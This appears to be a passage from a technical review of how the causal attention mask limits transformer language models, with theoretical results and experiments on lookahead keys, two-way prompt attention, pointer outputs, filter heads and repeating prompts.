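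One experiment tested the effect of the mask by training a small two-layer transformer with and without it on random shuffles of ten items, each a row of ten random zeros and ones. Everything else was identical, including the random seed. With the mask, the mean squared error was about 2.5, the same as for guessing. Without it, the error fell to 0.00015, and the trained weights formed a working solution different from the one in the proof.

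The theorem rules out only a perfect result, so it does not predict a failure this complete. A masked model that gave its output at the items' own positions could still restore the items that stay in place or move to a later position. Either the model did not learn to do this, or its output was read at positions before the items.

### Where the theorem applies

The proof covers a simplified transformer without feed-forward parts. Adding them would not help, because the invariance holds with them too.

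More importantly, the theorem applies only to output at the input's own positions. It doesn't rule out a model writing the list in its original order after the text, where the blank tokens are, and it has no bearing on whether a model can answer "Who loves pie?"

Alur and colleagues studied the task because language models often change their answers when the same facts or answer options appear in a different order. A model that first sorted its input would not have this problem. But sorting is only one way to become insensitive to order, so the theorem does not show that the problem is unavoidable.

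### A chain of lookups

Some tasks are possible with the mask but need a deeper model. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove this for a task in which the model has to follow a chain through several lists. Imagine a text with these parts, in this order:

1. the mayor of each city in each year
2. the city where each company had its head office in each year
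3. the employer of each person
4. a question: who was mayor in 2020 of the city where Ann's employer had its head office in 2015?

The model needs the lists in the opposite order from the text. It has to go from Ann to her employer, then to the city, then to the mayor. In general, there are $L$ functions and a query $w$ that supplies something new at each step, such as a year:

$$i_1 = f_1(w_1), \quad i_2 = f_2(w_2, i_1), \quad \dots, \quad i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L-1})$$

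The text gives $f_L$ first and $f_1$ last, and the query comes at the very end.

This order prevents the model from doing most of the lookups in advance. When it processes the entry saying that a company was in Leeds in 2015, it can attend to the earlier list of mayors, but it doesn't yet have the year needed to pick the right one. To look up the mayor in advance, it would have to store the mayors of Leeds for every year, and do the same for every other entry. Once the question arrives, the mask keeps the years from reaching any of the lists, so the last position has to do the lookups itself, one after another.

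A decoder with $L+1$ layers can do one lookup per layer, and its size has to grow only as a power of $\log n$ for a text of $n$ tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that a decoder with $L$ layers fails whenever

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads in each layer, $d$ the length of a head's vectors and $p$ the number of bits per entry. An encoder, which has no mask, needs only about $\log L$ layers. It can first send the query to every position. Every entry in every list can then do its next lookup at the same time, so that each result covers two steps of the chain, then four, then eight. With eight lists, three such rounds replace eight separate lookups.

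The difficulty comes from the mask and the late query together. If the same text began with the query, a masked model could also use this shortcut, because the list needed next always comes earlier in the text.

Like the proof by Sanford and colleagues for one-layer models, this one treats the transformer as a conversation between players. Each player holds one part of the text, and each layer is one round. In a round, a player can question the players before it, who reply with a number of bits proportional to $Hdp$ for each of the questioner's tokens. The players who reply do not remember the question, just as a position does not change when a later one attends to it. Round by round, the proof constructs a set of inputs that the later players can't tell apart, although many intermediate results are still possible. By the end, the last player has received the same messages for two versions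 of the first list that require different answers, so its answer to one of them must be wrong.

The argument also needs the earlier lists to be much longer than the later ones. A later player with a long list could ask enough questions for the replies to reveal everything in the earlier lists.

Unlike earlier limits on transformers with several layers, this one doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about computation. The mask makes the proof possible. Chen and colleagues show that proving a similar limit for encoders, which don't have the mask, would imply a breakthrough in the theory of circuits.

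The theorem describes how a model's size has to grow with very long texts, and has no direct consequences for models of today's size. For two layers, the bound is $n^{1/256}$, which is about 1.06 for a text of a million tokens. Every real model exceeds this, so the theorem doesn't identify a task that current models fail.

Writing out the intermediate results removes the difficulty. Chen and colleagues show that even a small one-layer model can solve the task if it first writes down the employer, then the city, and so on. Each result then appears at the end of the text, where the next lookup can start.

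*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the limit to models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which replaces the search over all positions with a running summary of fixed size. A small model with $L-1$ layers of full attention still can't solve the task when each full layer is paired with $2^{3L^2}$ layers of linear attention. For $L = 2$, that is one full layer and 4,096 linear layers.

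### Recomputing everything for each token

A model can predict the next token without a mask if it reprocesses the whole text for each new token. After "Ann loves pie", the vector at "Ann" can include information from "pie", and the model still has no access to tokens it has yet to predict. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) compares these unmasked models, called encoders, with ordinary decoders.

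Ewer and colleagues prove that, with two or more layers, encoders and decoders can each compute some functions that the other design cannot reproduce exactly. With one layer, the two are equivalent, because only the last position matters for the prediction and it can attend to everything in both designs. The proofs require exact equality and allow arbitrary vectors as input, so they don't show that either design does better on real text.

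The researchers also invented a task that should favour the encoder. Given the numbers $x_1$ to $x_n$, the model has to count the pairs that make a sum divisible by $n$ together with the last number:

$$\mathrm{Count3}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \left|\{(i,j) : x_i + x_j + x_n \equiv 0 \ (\mathrm{mod}\ n)\}\right| \ \mathrm{mod}\ n$$

Each answer becomes the next number in the sequence. Both $x_n$ and the divisor $n$ change at every step, so a decoder can't easily reuse what it computed at earlier positions, whereas an encoder can recompute from scratch each time.

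In the experiments, each sequence started with 16 random numbers and continued by this rule to a length of 64. Small encoders learned the task almost perfectly, and small decoders failed. A model with two-way attention only among the first 16 numbers did slightly better than the decoder but also failed. BERT, an older pretrained encoder, learned the task after fine-tuning, while fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o struggled, even when the prompt included code for computing the answer. These models had to answer immediately, without writing intermediate steps. Ewer and colleagues show with an explicit program that a decoder can do the task if it writes those steps.

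They also argue that a decoder of fixed width needs a number of layers proportional to $n$, but their proof depends on a conjecture. The conjecture is that any algorithm for the task needs either about $n^2$ steps after reading $x_n$, or about $n$ stored values that are useful only for that particular $n$. This looks too strong. When all the numbers are smaller than $n$, an algorithm can keep a tally of how often each number has occurred, updating it once per token. It can then go through the numbers once and, for each, look up how often the number that completes the sum has occurred. That takes about $n$ steps, and the tally remains useful for the next $n$. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the decoder's difficulty than the proof is.

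On more ordinary tasks, the encoder had a modest advantage:

| Test | Decoder | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text | 110.5 | 104.6 |
| Errors in working out what a pronoun refers to | 44.0% | 39.0% |
| Errors in working out family relationships | 0.9% | 0.5% |

It also learned addition from fewer examples and did better on numbers longer than those in its training data. All of these models were small, as their high perplexities show.

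Processing every prefix separately makes computation grow with the cube of the sequence length. At 10,000 tokens, each new token would require thousands of times as much work as in a decoder, so nobody is likely to build a large language model this way.

### Updating what the model has stored

A cheaper approach is to revise only some of the stored information as the text grows. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LaMemo*, tried this with Transformer-XL, a model that processes a text in segments and keeps the vectors of earlier tokens as a memory. In the original model, these vectors stay as they were. In LaMemo, each one also attends to newer tokens on its right, up to the point that the model has reached. The model then mixes the old and new results:

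$$C = \alpha\, C_{\text{left}} + (1-\alpha)\, C_{\text{right}}$$

Here $C_{\text{left}}$ is what the position collected from the tokens before it, $C_{\text{right}}$ is what it collects from the tokens after it, and $\alpha$ depends on how strongly it attended to each side. The model keeps $C_{\text{left}}$ and computes only the new part.

With a memory of 150 tokens, this lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 24.56 to 23.77, with the same number of parameters. It also did better than two designs that kept an additional memory of older text. Each prediction took 22 percent more operations, 191 million instead of 157 million.

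Song and colleagues revise only the attention keys, in a design called CASTLE. Each position has an ordinary key, which never changes, and a lookahead key, which collects information from later tokens. When the text has $t$ tokens, the lookahead key at position $s$ is

$$u_s^t = \sum_{r=s+1}^{t} \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{a_s \cdot b_r}{\sqrt{d}}\right) c_r$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are further learned projections of the vectors at those positions. The sigmoid gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of each later token to include. Unlike the weights of a softmax, these numbers do not have to add up to one, so a position can also ignore all the later tokens. When a new token arrives, the model only adds one more term to each lookahead key.

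In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the lookahead key at "Ann" could therefore contain "pie". The vector at "Ann" and the content retrieved from it would stay the same, so the model would not have to recompute anything derived from them. In principle, this allows lexical retrieval for "Who loves pie?", which the mask normally prevents.

The way CASTLE uses the lookahead keys makes this less direct than it sounds. The final score for position $s$ is

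$$\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}} - \mathrm{SiLU}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot u_s^t}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$$

SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so subtracting it can raise a score by at most about 0.28 but can lower it without limit. A head that searches for "pie" could therefore do little to promote "Ann". It would have to suppress "Pete" instead, because "jam" comes after his name. Song and colleagues found that training became unstable without SiLU, and they suggest that it helps the model discount old tokens that are no longer relevant.

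The experiments covered models of four sizes, each trained on 50 billion tokens. Lookahead keys lowered perplexity from 16.41 to 16.32 in the smallest model, which has 160 million parameters, and from 11.31 to 10.92 in the largest, which has 1.3 billion. The largest model's average score on eight standard tests rose from 50.3 to 50.7 percent without examples in the prompt, and from 50.0 to 51.8 percent with five examples. Limiting each lookahead key to a window of nearby tokens worked equally well, so most of the benefit seems to come from text that follows soon after each token. None of these tests isolates leftward retrieval, and whether the models use their lookahead keys for it is still unknown.

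Computing every version of every key during training would make training time grow with the cube of the text's length, as it does for an encoder. Song and colleagues avoid this by rearranging the calculation so that the model never constructs the lookahead keys explicitly. Training time then grows with the square of the text's length, as for an ordinary transformer. During generation, each head stores four vectors per position instead of two.

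### Two-way attention over the prompt

A model can also drop the mask for the prompt and keep it for the answer. For a prompt of $c$ tokens, position $i$ may then attend to position $j$ if $j \le i$, as usual, or if both positions are within the first $c$. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions that require facts from two to four documents, with up to 20 documents in the prompt.

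They fine-tuned eight Qwen and Llama models on about 20,000 questions, once with the ordinary mask and once with the new one. They then tested each model with the documents in their original order, in the order in which the reasoning needs them, and in the reverse of that order. The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary mask | Accuracy, two-way prompt | Advantage of reasoning order over reverse, ordinary mask | The same advantage, two-way prompt |
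|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27.1% | 30.3% | 8.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1% | 63.0% | 3.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.3% | 64.9% | 2.7 points | −0.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.1% | 40.9% | 3.7 points | 1.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 65.5% | 3.4 points | 2.6 points |

Two-way attention improved accuracy in all eight models and made the order of the documents matter less. We would expect this if the mask were part of the problem. With the mask, models do better when the first document in the chain of reasoning also comes first in the prompt, because tokens in the later documents can then attend to it.

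Order can't explain the whole improvement, though. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose by 5.8 points when the documents were in reverse order, but it also rose by 3.8 points when they were already in the best order for a masked model. The scores also reflect more than the ability to connect documents, since the models still answered a fairly large share of the questions correctly when Huang and colleagues removed the document needed for the first step.

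They also tested Flan-T5, a family of encoder-decoder models that process the prompt without a mask. Without fine-tuning on this task, the version with 3 billion parameters answered 47 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for Qwen2.5 3B when it had to answer immediately. This is weaker evidence about the mask than the fine-tuning experiment, which changes only the mask, because the two families also had different training data.

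Huang and colleagues do not report how much computation the change requires. The model still processes the prompt in a single pass and can store the prompt's keys and values while it writes the answer. But the stored vectors now depend on the whole prompt, so two requests that begin with the same document and end with different questions can no longer share them. In a conversation, the model would have to recompute the vectors for earlier messages whenever a new one arrived, or else apply the mask to the new message. The prompt also can't be used to train next-token prediction, because the model could copy the tokens it is supposed to predict.

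### A pointer at the output

The designs so far change what a position can contain or how other positions find it. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, keep the mask and change how the model turns its final vector into a word. An ordinary model scores every token in its vocabulary. Theirs does this too, but it has a second output, which points at earlier positions. It compares the vector at the last position with a key at every position in the text and converts the scores into weights $\alpha_t(\tau)$. The probability of a word is then

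$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{vocabulary}}(v) + \lambda_t \sum_{\tau \le t,\; x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

The sum adds the weights of all positions where the word $v$ occurs. If "Ann" occurs at positions 5 and 20 with weights 0.3 and 0.4, the pointer gives "Ann" a probability of 0.7. The model also computes $\lambda_t$, the share of the prediction that comes from the pointer. It learns when to copy without labels marking copied words.

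The pointer's keys come from vectors computed with the mask, so the key at "Ann" still contains nothing about pie. To answer "Who loves pie?", the rest of the model has to find the right name by one of the same routes as before. The pointer only makes it easier to then output that name.

Godey and Artzi trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with and without the pointer. They used full attention, a sliding window of 256 tokens, and a mixture of both. The last column of the table gives the results for finding a seven-digit number in texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

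| Attention | Standard tests | RULER | Finding a number in a long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 62.5 → 63.1 | 33.6 → 39.6 | 49.7 → 54.8 |
| Mixed | 62.2 → 62.6 | 33.2 → 37.8 | 58.2 → 83.6 |
| Sliding window | 61.6 → 62.5 | 7.9 → 29.2 | 14.3 → 99.4 |

The gains are largest in the sliding-window model because its ordinary layers can attend directly only to the latest 256 tokens, while the pointer can reach the whole text. The full-attention model could already reach the whole text, so its smaller gains are better evidence that the pointer helps with copying, not only with reaching distant tokens.

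The pointer adds only 0.5 percent to the number of parameters. It slows training by about 3 percent at this size, and by 1 percent or less in trials with architectures of 9 and 30 billion parameters. Generating a token takes 1 to 4 percent longer. The model also stores one more key per position, which adds 2 percent to the cache of the full-attention model.

Godey and Artzi attribute the improvement to how the training signal reaches the model, not to the mask. They argue that an ordinary output layer passes only a small part of that signal back to the rest of the model, because it has to compress scores for tens of thousands of words into a much shorter vector. The pointer provides a second path for the signal. Two further experiments support this explanation. Blocking the training signal that came through the pointer removed most of the benefit, and the pointer brought no improvement in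 models that predict single bytes, which have a vocabulary of only 257 entries.

The trained models with the pointer also had fewer induction heads, four compared with 13 to 15 in models without it, when tested on random sequences of 64 tokens that appeared twice. They still copied more accurately. This test only involved copying forwards. Nobody has reported whether the pointer also replaces anti-induction heads or narrows the gap between leftward and rightward retrieval.

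A key computed before the model reads the question can still lead to the right word, at least when the surrounding document gives enough clues about what the word is. Godey and Artzi fine-tuned their models to answer questions about a set of documents, but processed each document separately and let the question access them only through the pointer. With five irrelevant documents in the set, the models kept 90 to 97 percent of the accuracy they had with full access. With 500, they still gave the exact answer to 34 to 38 percent of the questions. Ordinary models that could access the documents only through the keys and values of their last layer scored 14 percent, no better than a model without the documents.

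## When the question comes after the text, and why reading twice helps

Because of the mask, when a passage comes before a question, the vectors at the passage's tokens are the same for every question that could follow. The model has to store what might be useful and search it later. When the question comes first, the model can use it while processing the passage, for example to mark a relevant sentence, but the vectors at the question's tokens contain nothing from the passage.

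### Searching a list by a criterion

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, compared the two orders on short lists. A typical prompt is a list of items (bus, peach, scooter, phone, pen) followed by a question about which one is the fruit. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they found 79 "filter heads", fewer than 2 percent of the model's attention heads, that attend from the last position to the item that fits the question.

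To find out what the filter heads use to search, the researchers moved attention queries from one prompt to another. Suppose the first prompt asks for a fruit, and the second lists a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone and asks for the vehicle. If the filter heads receive the first prompt's queries while the model processes the second, the model should answer "peach" instead of "scooter". Over 512 pairs of prompts, the model chose the item that fitted the first prompt's criterion 86 percent of the time.

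The transplanted attention query must hold the criterion itself, because the transplant still worked 80 percent of the time when the first list contained no fruit. Otherwise, the query might have held a particular fruit from that list, such as a plum, and led the model to the peach because a plum resembles a peach more than a watch. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model choose a fruit or a vehicle in 65 percent of cases.

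The attention keys describe the items. When the researchers also swapped the keys of two items, so that the watch had the peach's key, the model chose the watch 78 percent of the time.

The model depends heavily on these heads to choose an item. When the last position could attend only to the start marker in all 79 of them, accuracy fell from 100 to 22.5 percent. The same restriction on 79 random heads left accuracy at 99.6 percent. The model uses other methods for other tasks. Blocking the filter heads for counting lowered accuracy only to 90 percent, and the transplants almost never worked when the criterion was a rhyme.

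A filter head can work when the question comes last because being a fruit is part of what "peach" means, so the attention key at "peach" needs no information from the rest of the prompt. Answering "Who loves pie?" requires a group number or a pointer, because loving pie isn't part of what "Ann" means. Words before a list can also prepare the items for a later search. Putting the line "Recall the nationality of these people" before a list of names raised the success rate of transplanting a nationality criterion from 50 to 63 percent.

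### Marking matches in advance

With the question first, the same transplants had much less effect. These are the success rates in Gemma 2 27B:

| Source of the attention queries | Inserted with the question last | Inserted with the question first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the question last | 82% | 41% |
| Prompt with the question first | 19% | 6% |

Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model judged each item while processing the list. By the time it reaches "peach", it has read that the question is about fruit, so it can store a match flag there. The last position then only has to find the flag. This is similar to eager evaluation in programming, which computes a result as soon as possible, while lazy evaluation waits until the result is needed.

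They tested this in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by removing the flags, replacing the vectors at every item with vectors for the same word from a neutral text without a question. Accuracy fell to 46 percent when the question came first but stayed at 96 percent when it came last. The replacement therefore did little general damage, and the drop came from losing information from the question that was stored in the item vectors.

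Another experiment put a flag on the wrong item. For example, the list might contain a bus, a peach and a phone, and the question might ask for the vehicle. The researchers replaced the vectors for "phone" with those from a run that asked for an electronic device, where "phone" was the right answer. They replaced every other item's vectors with those from runs where that item was a wrong answer. They also replaced the vectors at the last two positions, one layer at a time, with those from a run that asked for the fruit. If the model relied on the criterion, it should answer "bus" or "peach". When the vectors at the last two positions were replaced in an early or middle layer, the model instead gave its highest score to "phone", the only item with a flag.

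With the question last, planting a flag made almost no difference, as the mask predicts.

A model can use both strategies at once. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, attention queries from prompts with the question first still worked in 40 percent of prompts with the question last, so the filter heads had encoded the criterion even where the model relied mainly on flags. Accuracy was 99.3 percent with either order, so for a short list and a simple criterion, the choice of strategy doesn't affect the result.

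### Passages are harder than lists

The order matters a great deal for longer texts. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 left-to-right models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3 percent when the passage came first and 54.5 percent when it came after the question and answer options, which is about the same as with no passage at all.

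Unfamiliarity with the order does not seem to be the main cause. The gap was nearly the same before and after instruction tuning, and five worked examples raised accuracy in the worse order by only 3.1 points. The models could also still retrieve the options, repeating them correctly about 94 percent of the time in either order.

Ok and Lee attribute the gap to the mask. When the options come before the passage, their vectors can't contain any evidence from it, so the last position has to compare the options with the passage by itself. They tested this by changing what the options could draw on:

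| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| The same, with the options blocked from attending to the passage | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| The same, with option vectors from the passage-first order | 60.5% |
| Question, options, passage, options again | 62.8% |

The last two results are good evidence that the models benefit from options whose vectors contain information from the passage. The blocking result is less clear. Blocking left accuracy 12 points below what the models reached with no passage, so it must have disrupted more than the flow of information from the passage.

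Results from other designs also fit the explanation. The gap was 2.3 points in Flan-T5, which processes the prompt without a mask, and close to zero in Dream, a diffusion model with two-way attention. It was 18.5 points in FalconMamba-7B, which has no attention but also processes text from left to right.

But when the question comes first, the passage's tokens can attend to the question and the options, so the mask alone doesn't make this order a bad one. A model could mark the relevant sentences, as Llama marked the peach. These models evidently did so too rarely, or could not use the marks. One difference is that whether an item in a short list is a fruit doesn't depend on the other items, whereas a sentence in a passage may count as evidence only in combination with others.

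### What a second copy adds

If the prompt appears twice, every token in the second copy comes after the whole first copy. The diagram shows which positions can attend to which when "Ann loves pie" appears twice:

| Position that attends | Ann (1st) | loves (1st) | pie (1st) | Ann (2nd) | loves (2nd) | pie (2nd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (1st) | ● | | | | | |
| loves (1st) | ● | ● | | | | |
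| pie (1st) | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| Ann (2nd) | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| loves (2nd) | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| pie (2nd) | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

The first "Ann" still can't attend to "pie", but the second one can. As a matrix of attention weights, the diagram has four blocks:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} A_{11} & 0 \\ A_{21} & A_{22} \end{pmatrix}$$

The mask leaves half of $A_{11}$ and $A_{22}$, the blocks for attention within each copy, empty. The block $A_{21}$, for attention from the second copy to the first, is full. With $k$ copies, the last one has $k-1$ full blocks, so its attention is closer to two-way attention. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) reports that token-labeling models improved with each extra copy, provided they had been fine-tuned to use the copies.

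A second copy is not the same as removing the mask, because the vectors it draws on still come from a left-to-right reading. But it makes lexical retrieval possible for a leftward question. If the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" appears twice, a model could answer in three steps:

1. The first "pie" stores "Ann" as its address.
2. The second "Ann" uses her name to find that address and copies "pie" from there.
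3. The last position searches for "pie" and finds it stored at the second "Ann".

Information still moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The second "Ann" also comes after the first occurrence of the question, so the model could give her a match flag instead. The second copy of the text provides positions that come after everything else, as blank tokens at the end would, but each of these positions starts with a word that the model can use in a search.

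### From recurrent models to chatbots

An early version of the idea came from work on recurrent models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) observe in *Just read twice* that such a model can keep only some of what it reads. If it reads "When did Galileo move to Florence?" before a biography of Galileo, it needs to keep only one fact, but if the biography comes first, it has to keep every fact it might be asked about.

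They make this precise with a task in which a model reads two sets, $A$ and then $B$, and must find out whether they have an element in common. A model that reads each set once has to store all of $A$ to compare it with $B$, so the memory it needs depends on which set comes first. If the input appears twice, they prove that a certain kind of recurrent model needs memory proportional only to the smaller set:

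$$\text{memory} = O\big(\min(|A|, |B|) \cdot n\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of bits that encode each element. If $B$ is the smaller set, the model can ignore $A$ the first time, store $B$, and compare it with $A$ the second time.

Repeating the passage and the question raised accuracy by an average of 11.0 points across 16 recurrent models and six tasks. Limited memory can't be the whole reason, because the transformers tested for comparison, which store every token's keys and values, gained nearly as much. A transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, improved from 42.5 to 51.1 percent, and another of the same size, trained on 50 billion, improved from 47.8 to 57.8 percent.

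*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) uses repetition in training instead of in the prompt. It mixes repeated sentences into ordinary training text so that the model can read each prompt just once.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested the method on seven commercial or widely used models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They sent each prompt twice in a row, without any explanation, and told the models not to reason in writing. Two copies gave better results than one in 47 of 70 comparisons and worse results in none. The other 23 showed no significant difference.

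A difference counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, which is a lenient threshold. If repetition had no effect, about seven of the 70 comparisons would pass it by chance, and roughly half of those would be losses. The actual result of 47 wins and no losses is therefore very unlikely to be luck. The extra length doesn't explain the wins either, since padding the prompt to the same length with full stops brought no improvement.

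The largest gain Leviathan and colleagues single out was on a task that listed 50 names and asked for the 25th, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.3 to 97.3 percent. When the prompt appears once, the model processes all the names before it reaches the number 25. Repeating the prompt puts the number before the second list, so the model could mark the right name when it gets there. This would help most in the middle of a list, where group numbers are imprecise, but they measured only the answers, not how the models found them.

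The gains were smaller on ordinary multiple-choice tests, in which the question came before the options, than when the options came first. This fits the mask explanation, since options that follow a question can already attend to it.

### Written reasoning as a second reading

When Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step, repetition made little difference. It won 5 of 28 comparisons, lost one and tied the other 22.

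A likely reason is that written reasoning already provides some of the same benefit. Every token the model writes comes after the whole prompt and can attend to all of it. Models also tend to begin by restating the task. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) describes reasoning models that do this without being told to, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) lists restating the problem as a recurring type of sentence in written reasoning. A restatement works like a partial second copy of the prompt, which the model can limit to the parts relevant to the question. The model can then write down intermediate results, which plain repetition does not provide.

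Ok and Lee's results for Gemini 3 Flash support this. Without reasoning, the model scored 11.8 points lower when the passage came last. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap shrank to 2.0 points. In their 21 smaller models, it shrank from 14.7 to 7.5 points, but this is weaker evidence because they scored the answers with reasoning by a different method. Accuracy was also lower with reasoning in both orders, at 58.1 percent with the passage first and 50.6 percent with it last, so the gap may have narrowed partly because accuracy fell more when the passage came first.

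Another, simpler explanation for the ties could be that reasoning already corrects, by whatever mechanism, most of the mistakes that a second copy would correct, so repetition has little left to improve. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could stop a model from restating the prompt in its reasoning and test whether repetition then helps again.

### Where repetition does not help

Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question. They tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on 500 questions from each of three reading datasets, with the question appearing one, three or five times. None of the differences was statistically significant.

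In most of their prompts, repeating the question could help little. When the passage comes first and the question follows three times, the passage's vectors are the same as if the question appeared once. The extra copies of the question can attend to the passage, but so can the first. One version put the question both before and after the passage, so the passage's tokens could attend to the first copy. Accuracy was about the same as with the question only at the end. DeepSeek-V3, for example, answered 63 percent of the questions in one dataset correctly either way.

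So encoding a passage with the question already in context did not help on these datasets, though most of the models already scored above 90 percent on one of them, which left little room for improvement. The contrast with Leviathan and colleagues' results suggests that much of the benefit of a full second copy comes from repeating the text, not the question. Ok and Lee's models gained 8.2 points from repeated options, but their original prompts put the options in an unfavourable place. Repetition seems most useful when it gives the model a later copy of something that came too early in the prompt.

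More repetition is not always better, either. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a single word up to 30 times and measured how likely the model was to produce it next. Directly after the last copy, the probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. When a new sentence began in between, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", it rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probability after such a sentence averaged 22 percent with three copies and 6.5 percent with 30.

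Wang reports this decline in all 13 models, measured as the drop in each word's probability from its highest value to its value after 30 copies. This drop can't be negative, because it is zero when the probability is highest after 30 copies and positive otherwise. The average curves are therefore better evidence, and they turned downwards in 12 of the 13 models.

This is consistent with the results for whole prompts. Repeating a prompt once gives only two copies of each word, except for words that already appeared more than once, and in most of Wang's models the peak came at three copies or later. Leviathan and colleagues also found that three copies of a prompt often worked much better than two on their list tasks. But Wang's experiment shows that the effect of repetition can reverse depending on where the answer has to appear, so an improvement on one prompt format may not carry over to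 another.

The benefit also varies between ordinary tests. In *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026), repetition raised Qwen2.5-3B's average on seven tests from 66.9 to 68.5 percent, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5 to 60.3 percent. Gemma 4's MMLU score also fell, from 74.0 to 72.9 percent, while Llama 3.2's rose from 54.1 to 54.8 percent.

### Repeating a question around an image

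A model that accepts images usually turns each one into hundreds or thousands of tokens, so an image can put a long distance between the question and the answer. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, tested four arrangements on two sets of visual questions. The scores are the percentage of groups of related questions that a model answered entirely correctly:

| Order | Qwen3-VL-8B, NaturalBench | Qwen3-VL-8B, Winoground | Gemma 3 27B, NaturalBench | Gemma 3 27B, Winoground |
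|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, image | 27.0 | 22.3 | 23.2 | 21.3 |
| Image, question | 35.1 | 31.8 | 22.6 | 20.8 |
| Question, image, question | 35.0 | 37.5 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Image, question, image, question | 37.4 | 40.3 | 25.5 | 31.8 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, putting the question first changed how the model represented the image. When the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, some of the vectors for parts of the image moved towards words such as "adult" and "chase". But the model still answered worse than when the question came last.

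Attention knockouts suggest why. On 250 yes-or-no questions, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to either the question or the image, in every layer:

| Blocked link | Change with the question first | Change with the question last |
|---|---|---|
| Last position to the question | +0.4 points | −5.6 points |
| Last position to the image | −9.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Last position to random text of the same length | +0.4 points | −0.8 points |

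When the question came last, the model answered from the question's tokens, which had already collected information from the image. When the question came first, the model answered from the image's tokens and did not measurably use a direct link to the question. Information about the question could still reach the last position through the image tokens, but evidently not well enough.

When the question appears both before and after the image, the first copy influences how the model processes the image, and the second can collect information from it. Padding the question-first prompt or adding more copies of the image closed little of the gap, and a short cue after the image helped less than the full question. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the repeated question lowered the NaturalBench score from 35.0 to 33.2 percent, so written reasoning does not always replace or improve on repetition.

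Repeating the image as well lets every part of the second copy attend to the whole of the first. Abhinandan and colleagues see this as a way around the mask, but avoiding the mask can't explain all of the gain, because Gemma 3 already has two-way attention within an image and its Winoground score still rose from 25.3 to 31.8 percent when the image was repeated. Familiar formats also matter. With the same number of images and questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.4 percent when each image came before its question, as in its training, and 35.4 percent when each question came first.

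### The cost of a second copy

A second copy doubles the number of prompt tokens and the size of the KV cache. It roughly quadruples the computation for attention within the prompt, because twice as many positions can each attend to twice as many others. The work of the feed-forward parts only doubles. For short prompts they account for most of the total, as Widjaja and colleagues' measurements for Qwen2.5-3B show:

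| Prompt | Average accuracy | Tokens in the cache | Operations to process the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 66.9% | 236 | 1.5 trillion |
| Two copies | 68.5% | 471 | 3.1 trillion |
| Two copies, with the first then deleted from the cache | 64.4% | 236 | 3.2 trillion |
| One copy and selected tokens | 68.3% | 280 | 2.5 trillion |

The model does the extra work before it starts its answer, when it can process all the tokens in parallel. This is why Leviathan and colleagues found no increase in response time, except with the Claude models on very long prompts. Written reasoning took far longer because the model produces it one token at a time.

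Deleting the first copy afterwards would avoid the larger cache, but Widjaja and colleagues found that the model then performed worse than if it had read the prompt only once. The second copy's vectors evidently do not replace the first copy's. They may contain information about where to find the earlier tokens instead of the tokens' content, or the model may perform poorly when the beginning of a text is missing.

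Repeating only part of the prompt takes less compute. Widjaja and colleagues trained a small network to pick out the 15 percent of tokens hardest for the model to predict, and appended those. This kept most of the gain. On the RULER long-context tasks, repeating 30 percent of the tokens and some of their neighbours raised accuracy at 16,000 tokens from 72.3 to 73.2 percent, while a full second copy brought no improvement.

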